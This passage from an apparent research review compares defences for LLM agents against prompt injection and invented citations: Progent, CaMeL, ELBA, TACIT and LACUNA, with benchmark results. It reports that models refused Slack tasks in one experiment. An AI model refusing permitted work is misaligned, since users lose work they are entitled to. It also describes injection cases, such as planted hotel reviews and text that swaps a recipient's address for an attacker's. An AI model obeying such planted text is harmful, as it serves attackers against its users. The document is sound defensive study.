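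An agent that obeys such text is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare, because it uses the user's authority to do what somebody else wants. To prevent this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects (Willison 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). The simplest design that follows this principle lets the agent start actions but never shows it the results. This makes injection through the results impossible, but an agent that can't see results is of little use for most tasks.

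### The bibliography agent with fixed tools and with free code

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. This rule guards against both attackers and the model's mistakes, since language models sometimes invent references. The agent has three functions. One searches DBLP and returns the identifiers of matching papers, one fetches the full entry for an identifier, and one appends an entry to the bibliography file. Suppose the user asks for the earliest paper on some topic.

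With fixed tools, the model makes one call at a time and reads each result. If the append function accepts any text, the model can pass it an invented entry. The developer can prevent this by replacing the append function with a combined tool that takes an identifier, fetches the entry from DBLP and writes it to the file. Every entry then comes from DBLP, whatever the model does. But the agent cannot run calculations, so to find the earliest paper the model must read the entries and compare the years itself. Coverage is unchanged, because a permitted way to do the task still exists. Utility may fall, because a model that reads 200 entries can easily overlook one.

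With free code, the agent can write a short program that fetches all the entries, sorts them by year and appends the first. However, the program can also call the ordinary function for writing files and put an invented entry in the bibliography. An operating-system sandbox doesn't prevent this if the program is allowed to write to the bibliography's folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a sandbox for Claude Code, a programming agent. Commands can read and write files in the current folder but can't change files elsewhere, and they can reach the internet only through a proxy that controls their connections. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox for individual commands doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools or external tool servers. To confine those too, the user has to run the whole agent inside a sandbox.

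A capability sandbox would provide both control and expressiveness, which Zhou and colleagues present as a choice. Their free code has unrestricted access to files, but the host could instead run the agent's program as a WebAssembly module with no file access and three imports: search, fetch, and the combined tool that fetches and appends. The program could then sort the entries in any order, and everything it wrote would still come from DBLP.

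This solution works because the host can fetch an entry again from its identifier, but it doesn't help with rules about where data may go. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may read a private file and may also contact a language model in the cloud. Both actions are legitimate and stay within the sandbox, but if the agent sends the file to the model, it leaks the contents. Preventing this requires restricting what the program does with the data between the two actions.

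### Rules on calls and their arguments

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, keeps fixed tools and adds rules about how the agent may use them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. For the bibliography agent, a rule might look like this in simplified notation:

```
allow fetchAndAppend when file == "refs.bib"
```

Conditions can compare values, match patterns in text, check whether a value is on a list, and combine other conditions. When the agent makes a call, Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it returns a message explaining the refusal so that the model can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

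Progent's rules can refer only to a tool's name and arguments. If the bibliography agent had a separate append function, no rule could reliably distinguish a genuine entry from an invented one, because both are text in the same format. The agent would therefore still need the combined tool.

*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language in which each policy is a pattern for permitted sequences of calls. A call can go ahead only if the calls so far, followed by this one, could begin a permitted sequence. A policy can also store a value from one step and compare it with a value in a later step, so it could let the agent append an entry only if an earlier fetch had returned exactly that entry. Schneider's monitors could enforce this rule too, since it depends only on what has already happened. Sapien also allows conditions in plain language, but a language model has to judge whether a call meets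 them, so those checks are less predictable.

Different requests need different rules, and nobody wants to write a new set each time. Progent has a language model write the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. In the email example, these rules allow only a search for the colleague's message. After reading the to-do list, the agent also needs to read other emails and post to Slack, so a language model proposes new rules. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically replaces P with a new policy P′ only when

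A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, for instance, Progent can immediately restrict messages to that name. If injected text tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, the solver detects that the rule adds a right. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, much as a program under Capsicum can narrow its capabilities but never widen them.

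### A program written before the agent reads any data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing which tools the agent calls. It builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

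Willison explains a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in his design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Injected text in the notes cannot make the quarantined model call a tool, but when the model extracts Bob's address, the text can make it return the attacker's instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker. To prevent this, the agent must track where the address came from. Rajani and colleagues also tracked where every value came from, as a remedy for confused deputies.

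Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL does this:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model as if it were a function.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
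4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

This is a form of information-flow control, which restricts where labelled data, and anything derived from it, may go. The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, but holding one does not give a program access to anything.

For the bibliography task, the program could loop through the search results, keep the entry with the earliest year and append it. A policy could require that the entry came only from DBLP, which would block an entry that the privileged model had written into the program. But the privileged model never receives the search results. If its search term was poor, the program can try a better one only if the model wrote instructions for that case in advance.

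CaMeL uses a small version of Python in which programs cannot define their own functions, according to Odersky and colleagues, or use unrestricted `while` loops, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. Odersky and colleagues argue that allowing functions would make it very hard to check data flows before a program runs. Suppose a program can pass functions around as values and contains the call `f(x)`. To find where `x` may go, a checker must determine which functions `f` could stand for. That depends on how values move through the rest of the program, including through `f` itself, so the checker has to work out the possible functions and the data flows together, for the whole program. A precise analysis also has to distinguish calls to the same function from different places, which makes the problem EXPTIME-complete. This means that for some programs, any correct method needs time that grows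 exponentially with the program's length.

This argument is less convincing as an explanation of CaMeL's own restrictions, because CaMeL tracks data while the program runs, when `f` already refers to a specific function. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that labels can work in a language with functions and recursion. It gives a computer-checked proof that restricted data can't influence results outside its permitted flow, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers programs that a language model generates. Programs can relax the restrictions, but only with an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which information can escape where CaMeL's tracking ends.

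A small language makes it easier to examine a program before it runs. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, translates a program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before the agent calls any tool. It can require, for example, that the program eventually close any incident ticket it opens. Because CaMeLoT examines the program's text, it can enforce this kind of rule, which Schneider's monitors can't. But it treats each loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

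*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is a poor basis for such checks, because it doesn't fix the types of values in advance and errors can redirect a program in ways that are hard to predict. The paper recommends a domain-specific language with explicit conditions and bounded loops.

### ELBA and the types of permitted actions

Typed code gives the agent a much larger language and lets a compiler reject programs that break the rules. A type describes a kind of value, such as a number or text. In Haskell, types also record effects, which are interactions with the outside world such as writing a file. A function of type `Int -> Int` can do any calculation with a whole number but can't write a file.

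Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, uses Haskell types to express the rule about DBLP. In simplified form, the three functions have these types:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI identifies a publication. A computation of type `BibIO` can have only the effects of these three functions. A `Trusted Bib` is a bibliography entry in a wrapper that agent code cannot create or change, and the agent can get one only by fetching it from DBLP. ELBA requires the agent's whole program to have the type `BibIO ()`, where `()` means that it returns no value.

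The model can now write a program that fetches the entries, sorts them by year and appends the earliest. If the program tries to append invented text, the compiler rejects it because the text is not a `Trusted Bib`. The compiler also rejects a program that calls Haskell's ordinary function for writing files, because that function has the broader effect type `IO`. No part of a rejected program runs, so it changes nothing. ELBA sends the error to the model, which tries again.

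A `Trusted Bib` works much like a capability, since the program can't forge one and needs one to write. But the rule can cause false rejections. If DBLP misspells an author's name and the user asks the agent to correct it, the compiler will reject any program that tries, because the correction would change a trusted entry. The developer could add a function for approved corrections, but would then have to decide which corrections count as safe.

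Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent look at data before deciding what to do next. The generated program can fetch one search result and call the language model again with that result in the prompt. The second call might produce a program that tries a better search term. This new program must have the same effect type as the first or a stricter one, so text in the search result may influence the agent's choices but can't give it new rights.

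ELBA's file library works in a similar way. A program can open a file only with a `Path`, an unforgeable value that covers one folder and everything inside it. The program can use that `Path` to make a narrower one for a subfolder and pass it to a sub-agent, which is another model call that handles part of the task. A `Path` resembles WASI's preopened directories, except that different parts of one program can receive different folders.

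For information-flow control, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library called LIO. As a program reads data, LIO updates a label that summarises everything the program has read. After the program reads an untrusted web page, LIO blocks actions that require more trustworthy data. To keep those actions available, the agent can let a sub-agent read the page and return its answer as a sealed value. The agent can pass this value, without reading it, to tools that accept it, so the agent's label doesn't change. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the sub-agent can still use whatever tools its label allows.

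LIO performs these checks while the program runs, so a program may have done part of its work before LIO stops it. ELBA automatically retries programs that the compiler rejects, but not programs that fail while running.

### ELBA's soundness theorem

Zhou and colleagues proved that adding a language model to a typed language doesn't weaken the guarantees of its types. They start with a programming language L and define a trace as the sequence of tool calls with observable effects that a program makes in one run. A property P belongs to a type t if it holds for the traces of every program of that type:

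if e has type t in L, then P(traces(e)) holds

For `BibIO ()`, P could be the rule that every entry the program writes comes from DBLP. Zhou and colleagues then extend L with an instruction that requests a program of a given type from a language model. The theorem is that every such property that holds in L also holds in the extended language.

The proof replaces each request to the model with an ordinary function in L. That function calls the model, checks the type of the program it returns, and runs the program only if the check succeeds. The returned program may contain further requests, which the proof replaces in the same way, starting with the most deeply nested. The result is an ordinary program in L with the same type and traces as the original, so P holds for the original as well.

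The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The system checks every generated program against the expected type before running it.
- The developer's own code, including the code that handles retries, is also in the typed language.
- There is a limit on how deeply requests to the model can be nested.
- L has a function that can check and run generated code.
- The model always gives the same answer to the same request. Real models don't, but a developer can store and reuse the answers where this matters.

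The theorem holds even if the model is trying to break the rules. But it doesn't show that a particular library enforces the right rule. If a mistake in `dblpFetchBib` made it return text from some other website as a `Trusted Bib`, the generated programs would have the same fault. In practice, the developer must also disable Haskell's few features for bypassing types, which the compiler setting Safe Haskell does.

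The traces include tool calls but not requests to the language model, so the theorem doesn't limit what the company running the model can learn from the prompts.

### TACIT and data the model must not see

Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT for cases where the user doesn't trust the model itself. The agent sends pieces of Scala code to TACIT, which compiles and runs them. An experimental feature of the Scala compiler records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. The type `String -> Int` describes a function that turns text into a number without using any capability. If the function also writes to a file called `log`, its type is `String ->{log} Int`.

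Suppose the bibliography agent uses a model in the cloud and has to work with an unpublished manuscript that the user doesn't want the model to see. TACIT gives the agent's program the manuscript as a `Classified` value, which is sealed. The program can process the text only by passing a function to the value's `map` operation, and `map` accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

```
manuscript.map(text => text.length)                  // accepted
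manuscript.map(text => { log.write(text); 0 })       // rejected
```

The result of the first line is another classified value. If the program prints it, the user sees the length of the manuscript, but the cloud model receives only a row of asterisks. The program can also send a classified value to a separate model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own computer, and that model's answer is classified too.

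The local model could read the manuscript and list the topics that need references. But the compiler would reject a program that then searched DBLP for those topics, because the search would send them over the network. It would do so even if the user didn't mind revealing them. The user could instead read the list on the screen and type the topics into a new request, which takes more effort but leaves the decision with the user.

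Access to files lasts only for one block of code. The program requests a folder and supplies the block that will use it, and TACIT passes the block a capability for that folder. If the block tries to return a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects it, because the function's type would have to include the folder's capability, which doesn't exist outside the block. Redell's pattern for revoking access leaves the program with a reference that stops working, whereas TACIT prevents the program from keeping the reference at all. TACIT still checks file names while the program runs and rejects any that lead outside the folder.

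All this depends on the types being accurate. Scala normally lets programmers override a value's type or inspect objects in ways the compiler can't follow. According to the *Safe Mode* page of Scala's documentation, such features are sometimes essential but should not be available in unreviewed code written by an agent. TACIT therefore compiles agent code in safe mode, which removes them. The basic system of capability tracking has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode still needs a further proof.

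TACIT also avoids the difficulty that Odersky and colleagues saw in how CaMeL handles functions. Because a function's type lists the capabilities it may use, the compiler can check each function separately instead of tracing values through the whole program. Agents can therefore use recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments.

However, TACIT tracks what code can do, while CaMeL tracks where data came from. In the example of Bob's document, TACIT's classified values would stop the agent from sending out a secret document. But if the document were not classified and the agent could email anyone, they would not stop the agent from sending it to an address that an attacker had supplied. To prevent that, a developer would need to add something like ELBA's trusted entries, but for addresses.

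### LACUNA and gaps in a running program

In TACIT, ordinary agent software runs the loop and the model supplies one piece of code at a time. LACUNA, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *LACUNA*, puts the model's work inside a running program. The developer leaves a gap, gives it a type and describes the task in ordinary language. Part of a bibliography program might look like this:

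```
val earliest: TrustedBib = agent("choose the earliest of these entries")
appendToBibFile(earliest)
```

When the program reaches the gap, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables. If the program has already stored the search results in `entries`, the model might return `entries.minBy(_.year)`. LACUNA then compiles this code as if the developer had written it there. If the compiler accepts it, the code runs and the program continues. Otherwise the model receives the errors and tries again.

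The model's code can contain further gaps. It could run a search, store the results and leave a gap for the next decision, which the model fills after seeing the results. The model can also write its own loop, or divide a long bibliography among several parallel calls. LACUNA is the most flexible of these designs because the generated code can organise the agent's work as well as carry out individual actions.

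The variables available at a gap determine what the code there may do. For example, the code can use a folder only if the gap is inside a block with access to that folder. This restriction requires capability tracking, which is optional in LACUNA. Without it, the compiler checks only ordinary types.

LACUNA compiles each piece of generated code before running any of it. Suppose the model's code appends an entry to the file and then returns a number where the program expects an entry. The compiler rejects the code, so the file doesn't change. An agent that runs unchecked Python might append the entry before reaching the error. Code that compiles can still fail halfway, for example if the network connection drops after the first of two appends.

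LACUNA can also make classified values more useful. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function for `map` without seeing the manuscript. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap, which a trusted local model fills with code after reading the manuscript. The compiler still rejects the function if any part of it uses a capability.

### What each design trusts and what it leaves open

Each of these designs depends on some components working correctly, and each leaves some kinds of harm to other defences.

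| Design | What it trusts | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The user's request, the first set of rules, the solver and whoever approves changes | The set of allowed calls never grows without approval | Harmful choices among allowed calls, and misleading answers to the user |
| CaMeL | The user's request, the privileged model's program, the interpreter and the policies | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program (a design aim, without a soundness theorem) | False information from the quarantined model, and flows outside the tracked part |
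| ELBA | The Haskell compiler and the libraries that define permitted actions | Generated programs have every property that their type guarantees | What the model's provider learns from prompts |
| TACIT | The Scala compiler, the runtime, TACIT's library and the local model | Agent code cannot pass classified data to the cloud model or an unauthorised destination | Timing and external commands |
| LACUNA | The Scala compiler, the runtime and the developer's program | Generated code has the expected type and, with capability tracking and safe mode, only the rights available at the gap | Rights the developer granted unnecessarily, and programs that never finish |

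None of these designs ensures that the agent's answer is correct. In the bibliography program, `entries.maxBy(_.year)` has the same type as `entries.minBy(_.year)`, but it chooses the latest paper instead of the earliest. The compiler accepts both, and with either one the program writes only genuine entries from DBLP. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend tests or human review to find such mistakes.

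Timing can reveal secrets even when a program sends nothing. A function that processes a classified manuscript could take longer if the text contains a particular word, and anyone who measured the delay would learn whether the word was there. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from what TACIT guarantees to prevent. A limit on running time would reduce how much each run could reveal, but might also stop a legitimate program from finishing a long manuscript.

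The developer must also grant each gap in a LACUNA program only the capabilities it needs. If a gap needs only to read the bibliography but can also send email, injected text may cause the model to send an email, and the compiler will allow it because the gap has that capability. Zhao and colleagues saw a few injected instructions succeed in their tests, which they consider consistent with this limit.

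External commands weaken the guarantees of typed code because they run outside the language. If TACIT lets an agent start a program such as `git`, the Scala compiler can't control what that program does with the files it can reach. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and also running TACIT inside an operating-system sandbox.

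## Experiments that change only the language an agent writes in

A guarantee about what an agent cannot do is of little use if the agent can no longer do its job. To measure how much checked code reduces performance, researchers give one model the same tasks under two conditions. In the baseline condition, the model makes ordinary tool calls. In the other, it writes programs that call the same tools as functions. Because the tools are the same, no task should fail because the agent lacks an access right. Any loss must come from the checker or from the model's inability to write a working program that the checker accepts. These tests therefore measure utility and provide almost no information about coverage.

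### Code compared with tool calls

Switching an agent from tool calls to code changes how well it works, even if nothing checks the code. CodeAct, a 2024 system whose model acted by writing programs, was an early demonstration. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct's success rate on tasks with several tools was up to 20% higher than with ordinary calls, and that it needed 30% fewer turns.

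Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison with 14 newer models, released between November 2024 and July 2026. Their 309 tasks tested whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with tool calls, and two models from the GPT-5.6 family gained 10.6 points with code. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 20 and 27 points. All three wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script of more than one line failed with a syntax error. The test allowed only one attempt per script, so the models could not correct the mistake.

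### TACIT on customer service

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT, their system for checked Scala code, on τ²-bench. In this benchmark an agent deals with a simulated customer, using a company's tools and following its policies. They used two of its domains, an airline and a shop, and turned each tool into a Scala function such as this one:

```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
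```

Odersky and colleagues ran every task ten times with each of three models. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Model | Domain | Tool calls | TACIT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | 3.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | 2.4 |
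| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | 0.9 |

Any one of these gains could be chance, but if the language made no difference, all six comparisons would show a gain only about one time in 64.

Odersky and colleagues credit two features of the typed interface. First, it specifies what each function returns. The Scala type `Reservation` lists the fields in advance, whereas an ordinary tool returns text in JSON, a general format for structured data, and the model has to infer the structure from that text. Second, the compiler's error messages help the model correct its mistakes.

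*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) provides independent evidence for the first explanation. Rai built a mock company with 42 tools for things like billing, chat and calendars, and gave three models 119 tasks. The models either made tool calls or wrote Python scripts. Some of the scripting models saw a description of what each tool returned, and others saw only that it returned some dictionary or list.

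| Model | Tool calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

For the two weaker models, code was better than tool calls with the descriptions and much worse without them. This makes sense because a model that makes one call at a time sees each result before it goes on, while a model that writes a whole script without descriptions has to guess the structure of results it hasn't seen. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and did not use a typed language, so the experiment is evidence that the information is useful, not that types themselves are.

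The second explanation looks weaker. An error message can't help with code that compiles the first time, and the largest gain, 3.7 points, came from gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks, where only 0.32% of the code snippets needed a retry. The smallest gain came from DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks, where 7.93% needed one.

The comparison also lacks a third condition, in which agents write unchecked code with the same typed functions. TACIT's agents wrote checked code and the baseline agents wrote no code, so these figures don't show whether, or how much, the checking hurt performance. Agents writing unchecked code might have gained as much, or more.

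### How compiler errors go back to the model

Suppose an airline agent writes a program to tell a customer about a fee, and the program contains the string `s"The fee is $200"`. In this kind of Scala string, a dollar sign introduces a variable, so the program doesn't compile. The agent receives the compiler's message, corrects the dollar sign and resubmits the program. Odersky and colleagues list this among the recurring mistakes, along with breaches of Scala's rules about missing values, neither of which involves a forbidden action.

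LACUNA and ELBA retry in the same way. In LACUNA the developer limits the number of attempts, and if they all fail, the surrounding program gets an error that it can handle in some other way. How often code needs another attempt varies enormously:

| System | Tasks | Model | How often code needed another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | τ²-bench, both domains | Three models | 0.32% to 7.93% of snippets |
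| ELBA | AgentDojo | Four models | 0.13 retries per run on average |
| LACUNA | BrowseComp-Plus | deepseek-v4-flash | 8.6% of snippets |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench retail | deepseek-v4-flash | 22.4% of snippets |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench retail | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 3.2% of snippets |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench telecom | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 89% of snippets |

AgentDojo is a set of office-style tasks that researchers use to test prompt injection, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of hard research questions.

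Retries add little time in TACIT and ELBA. A TACIT snippet that failed usually compiled after one or two more attempts, and each compilation took less than a second. Zhou and colleagues found that ELBA spent 3.4% of its running time on retries and the model used up its attempts in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

A second attempt often succeeds even without an error message, so success after an error message doesn't show that the model learned from it. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) took 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm and let a small model try again up to five times. The model succeeded in 85.3% of cases with feedback about the failure and 68.3% without feedback. But feedback about a different failure on the same task worked just as well, at 86.1%, as did one fixed set of instructions. The useful part seems to have been general advice about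 the task. This finding may not carry over to compiler errors, which are more specific than the robot feedback, which came from a short list of standard messages. Still, a proper test of compiler messages would compare them with a second attempt without feedback and with a few lines of advice about Scala in the first prompt.

### LACUNA's larger losses

LACUNA did worse than TACIT on τ²-bench, though Zhao and colleagues don't quite say so. With deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks across four sets. Zhao and colleagues describe this as on par with the benchmark's tool-calling agent, but they report 90.0% for that agent.

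| Tasks | deepseek-v4-flash, tool calls | deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA | gemini-3.1-flash-lite, tool calls | gemini-3.1-flash-lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| All | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

Each task ran only once, but a gap of 14 points over 392 tasks is far too large to put down to luck.

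The losses don't follow the rejection rates, though rejected code is a plausible cause, since the DeepSeek model had to regenerate code about seven times per retail task. The Gemini model lost almost 9 points on retail, where the compiler rejected only 3.2% of its snippets. It lost less than a point on telecom, where the compiler rejected 89%, because it solved hardly any tasks there with tool calls either.

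It may matter more that LACUNA, unlike TACIT, replaces the ordinary agent loop. Every customer message starts a new gap in a program, and the program's session carries the conversation from one turn to the next. Zhao and colleagues concede that an ordinary loop may manage the history of a long conversation more efficiently. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, which could well hurt a model that has to write a program more than one that has to pick the next call. I would therefore attribute the 14 points to LACUNA as a whole rather than to type checking alone.

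On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent had to answer 830 questions using a collection of about 100,000 documents, with one function for searching and one for fetching a document. The DeepSeek model answered 27.1% correctly, making about 15 searches per question. Two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking does not reduce accuracy, but they give no result for a tool-calling agent on these questions, so the figure can't support that conclusion. It does show that a model can carry out long research in this form.

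### A smaller version of Python

The missing comparison between code with and without restrictions comes from a different system. In *QUASAR*, Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a language that separates a program's calculations from its calls to the outside world. This makes it easy, for example, to collect several actions and ask the user to approve them together. Models wrote the new language badly because they had never seen it, so the researchers had them write Python, which a translator converts into the new language. The translator can't handle all of Python, so the model has to do without features such as classes.

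Mell and colleagues had GPT-5 write programs in full Python and in the restricted version. On 1,000 questions about photographs, accuracy was 71.8% with full Python and 71.4% with the restricted version. On the 93 tasks in AgentDojo, it was 64.5% and 63.4%, a difference of one task. Sending the translator's error messages back to the model raised the restricted version's accuracy to 72.3% and 67.7%, above full Python's, but the full Python programs got no second attempt.

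This is the clearest evidence that an agent can lose language features with almost no loss in performance. The programs were short, and such programs seldom need the missing features. Small models may adapt less well. GPT-4.1-nano reached only 65% on the photograph questions. Training it on 900 programs written by GPT-5 raised this to 71%, and the share of its programs that ran without an error rose from 92% to 99%.

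### Citations that cannot be invented

ELBA's bibliography agent can write only entries from DBLP. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent that had a web search tool, asking both for bibliographies on 100 computer science topics. Both agents used the model Sonnet 5. The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI were wrong.

The ordinary agent hallucinated 19 of its 1,002 citations, while ELBA's agent hallucinated none of its 925. The ordinary agent also made about 4 times as many model calls, produced 2.5 times as many output tokens (the units of text that models process) and read 65 times as many input tokens. Much of the extra input probably came from search results, which an ELBA program can sort and filter without showing them all to the model. Rai's scripting agents likewise used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than the tool-calling ones.

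The hallucination count of zero follows from the design, provided DBLP's own entries are right. The experiment also shows that the ordinary agent gets about one citation in fifty wrong, which is the harm that the restriction prevents. But this test changed the tools as well as the language, since one agent had DBLP and the other had the web. An agent making ordinary tool calls would also have scored zero if it had used the combined fetch-and-append tool. The hallucination count doesn't measure usefulness, either. ELBA's agent wrote 77 fewer citations, and a bibliography with no invented papers can still leave out the important ones.

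### Repairing software

The customer service benchmark already defined the tools an agent needs, and TACIT's functions copied them one for one, in a few hundred lines of code per domain. It is harder to list in advance what a programming agent needs, because it searches unfamiliar files, runs whatever test commands a project uses, and combines shell commands as it goes.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on general programming with SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems reported on GitHub, which the agent has to fix by changing the code. With MiniMax M2.5, the agent solved 41.7% of them using TACIT and 43.3% using its usual tools. They suggest that TACIT did slightly worse because general programming relies on shell habits that are less natural to express through its functions.

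That may be true, but the difference is five tasks, which is well within chance. A fall of the same size also occurred in an experiment with no capability restrictions. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) replaced the usual tools of two programming agents with one tool that ran any Python or shell commands. On 100 problems of the same type, Claude Code's success rate fell by 1.7 percentage points and Codex's rose by 0.3, and neither change was statistically significant.

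The clearer effect was on cost. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code produced 40% more output tokens on these problems, partly because it had to write a small script for every file edit. For Codex, the same change cut costs by about 20%, since it could combine several commands in one script. An awkward language can make an agent more expensive without making it fail, which a table of solved tasks will not show.

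For shell work, TACIT also has to rely on a list of permitted commands instead of types. A short list will block some legitimate repairs, while a long one gives the agent much of the authority that the types were meant to withhold. Results from one model on one set of programming problems are weak evidence of how often agents will face this problem, particularly on jobs such as setting up a new server, where nobody can list the commands beforehand.

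## Experiments that restrict data flow and replanning

In nearly all the experiments so far, an agent could pass any tool's result to any other tool and change its plan after every result. Prompt injection depends on these freedoms, so designs that protect against it restrict where data may go, make the agent plan before it reads anything, or both. These restrictions can make an agent fail far more tasks than type checking did, but how many more depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

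### How AgentDojo works

Designers of such defences mostly test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. It simulates a person's accounts and gives an agent tools for using them. Its four suites of user tasks cover banking, office work, Slack and travel. Each suite also has injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. The benchmark plants text promoting one of these goals in data the agent is likely to read while working for the user. In one travel run, for example, the user asks the agent to book a particular hotel, whose reviews contain a planted recommendation for a different one.

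AgentDojo pairs every user task in a suite with every injection task in that suite. The Slack suite has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, for 105 combinations. After each run, the benchmark checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and both can happen in the same run. An agent that does nothing resists every attack, so a resistance score means little without a utility score.

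### Policies on and off in ELBA and CaMeL

Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack suite, with and without their information-flow policies. Without the policies, CaMeL still plans in advance but no longer checks where data goes, while ELBA, which can replan, places no restrictions on what a program does with Slack. Comparing the four combinations allows separate estimates of the effects of the policies and of planning in advance.

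ELBA's policies follow the principle that when a model reads untrusted data, its rights fall to those of the data's source. A stranger's web page therefore can't cause an agent that reads it to take a privileged action. An agent that has read sensitive messages can't request a web page, since the request might reveal something about them. These rules stop real attacks, but they could also stop an agent from opening a link in a private message when its user had asked it to, which is the kind of false rejection we would expect from Schneider's analysis.

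The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With Opus 4.7, ELBA without policies completed 18 tasks, and CaMeL with policies completed 5. Of the 13 lost tasks, the policies account for 8 to 10 and planning in advance for 3 to 5, depending on which restriction is added first. Switching from ELBA to CaMeL, which adds planning in advance, loses 3 tasks with the policies off and 5 with them on. Turning on the policies loses 8 tasks in ELBA and 10 in CaMeL.

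With GPT 5.4, by contrast, CaMeL completed one more task than ELBA when the policies were off, so planning in advance apparently didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. When the policies were on, CaMeL completed five fewer. The results for the other two models fall in between. Across all four models, CaMeL completed 61 of 84 tasks with the policies off, and ELBA completed 64. With the policies on, CaMeL completed only 20, and ELBA completed 37.

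This comparison is too weak to establish that planning in advance only hurts in combination with policies. The two systems enforce different policies, so some of the gap between 20 and 37 may come from CaMeL's particular rules. They also use different programming languages and prompts. With the policies off, ELBA failed mostly because models refused to do the task, which has nothing to do with planning. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary tool-calling agent to show how many of the 21 tasks these models could complete without either system.

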